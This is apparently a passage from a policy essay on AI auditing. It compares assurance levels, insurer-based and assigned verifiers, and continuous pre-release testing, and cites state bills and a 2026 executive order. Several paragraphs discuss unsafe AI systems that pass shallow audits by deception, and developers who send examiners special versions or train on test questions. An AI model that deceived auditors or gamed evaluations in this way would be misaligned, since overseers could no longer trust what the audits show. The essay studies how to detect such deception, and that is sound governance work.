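Brundage and colleagues accept that most audits won't rule out deception, and want auditors to state how far short each audit falls. They recommend their lowest level of assurance as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and the second level soon for the leading companies. The second level requires more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. Auditors might see a model's internals, training records and computing budgets, and interview staff. Particularly sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

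The theory gives a good reason to label audits this way. Suppose half of the 70 unsafe systems could pass a shallow audit by deception, but only a tenth could pass a deep one. A system that passes the shallow audit then has a 46% chance of being safe, and one that passes the deep audit has an 81% chance. A user who would lose as much by approving an unsafe system as by rejecting a safe one should reject the first system and approve the second, although both certificates show a pass.

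Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their underlying assumptions no longer hold. Governance might need only periodic review, while a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh assessment, and software would continuously monitor fast-changing parts of the system. This would tie the certificate to the deployed system much more closely than California's two laws do. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

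A sceptic could reply that labels mostly help developers advertise, because buyers may remember that a system passed and forget the level. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, so an honest developer can't volunteer for them to distinguish itself from a skilful deceiver. Several contributors to the proposal also work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, so they may gain if demand for assessments grows.

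The sceptic is probably right that buyers will ignore the labels, but regulators and insurers could still use them, by refusing to give any legal weight to an audit below a certain level. Without labels, they would have to work out from each private contract how much the auditor could see.

### Should an insurer replace the referee?

An AI Frontiers essay, also published by the Institute for Law and AI, argues against letting developers select and pay their verifiers. It argues that verifiers will compete for developers' business, and a strict verifier may lose it. Supporters of private verifiers hope that competition will instead make them better at their work. Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five of these organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court.

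The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance as the alternative. Although the developer pays the premium, the insurer has a reason to examine the system properly because it must pay for the damage from its own capital if it underestimates the danger. A certifier that doesn't have to pay for damage loses at most its reputation and its licence.

The evidence from Gujarat supports the objection to client-paid auditors but doesn't address insurance. Insurers would also have too little incentive to prevent the worst harms, because their losses are capped at what they can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and the insurer can pay at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, of which the insurer bears $10 million. If a safeguard would eliminate the risk for $50 million, the public would want the developer to install it, but the insurer wouldn't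 find it worth requiring. An insurer also has a financial reason to prevent only damage that a court can trace to its client.

A developer that can fool a certifier can try the same filter on an insurer. A policy could let the insurer refuse payment if the developer lied, similar to the rule of rejecting everything once falsification is detected. The insurer would have a strong incentive to refuse, but victims would then have to recover their losses from the developer, which may be unable to pay.

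Defenders of verifiers can reasonably reply that clients can pay verifiers without controlling them, since a regulator could assign the verifier, set the fee and order repeat audits, as in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act already gives the government power over licences and requires verifiers to prove their independence from the industry. Adding random assignment to that bill would be a much smaller change than creating an insurance market for disasters. The two approaches could also be combined, with insurers paying for ordinary harms and assigned verifiers examining the risks no insurer can cover.

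### Tests as repairs or as permission

In an essay on the Committee for Justice's website, Depp argues that this argument about referees starts from the wrong goal, because no finite set of tests can prove that a changing AI system will behave well with every user, tool and update. He wants developers to test continuously to find and correct faults, and he opposes government approval before release. He cites a maxim from drug manufacturing that quality must be built into a product and can't be tested into it. He also argues that a licence would favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and that customers might mistake it for a guarantee.

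The theory lends some support to Depp's conclusion, for a reason he doesn't give. If a private test has no consequences, a developer has nothing to gain by sending the examiner a special version, so the examiner sees the real faults. A developer that already wants a safe product would learn more from such a test than from an official exam. The June 2026 executive order that Depp describes is close to this approach. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and it disclaims any power to require a licence.

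But a test without consequences does little to change a developer that is content with an unsafe product. Before the reforms in Gujarat, polluting plants could count on a good report, so they had little reason to clean up. The user also has to decide whether to buy or permit a system, even if no one has certified it. An imperfect test can give her enough evidence to make approval better than rejection, even if it doesn't prove that the system is safe.

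Depp's warning about permission applies only weakly to the new state laws. SB 813 expressly doesn't make an audit a condition of release, and Illinois publishes the audit findings and leaves others to judge them. The emergency power that the federal bill gives the Secretary of Commerce is closer to what Depp fears.

A regulator could let developers take confidential tests during development, with no penalty for bad results, and have a separate team run the official audit later with new questions. The tests and the audit would have to be kept strictly separate. If the official audit reused the confidential questions, developers could train on them, and if the early results leaked to the regulator, developers would have a reason to falsify those too.
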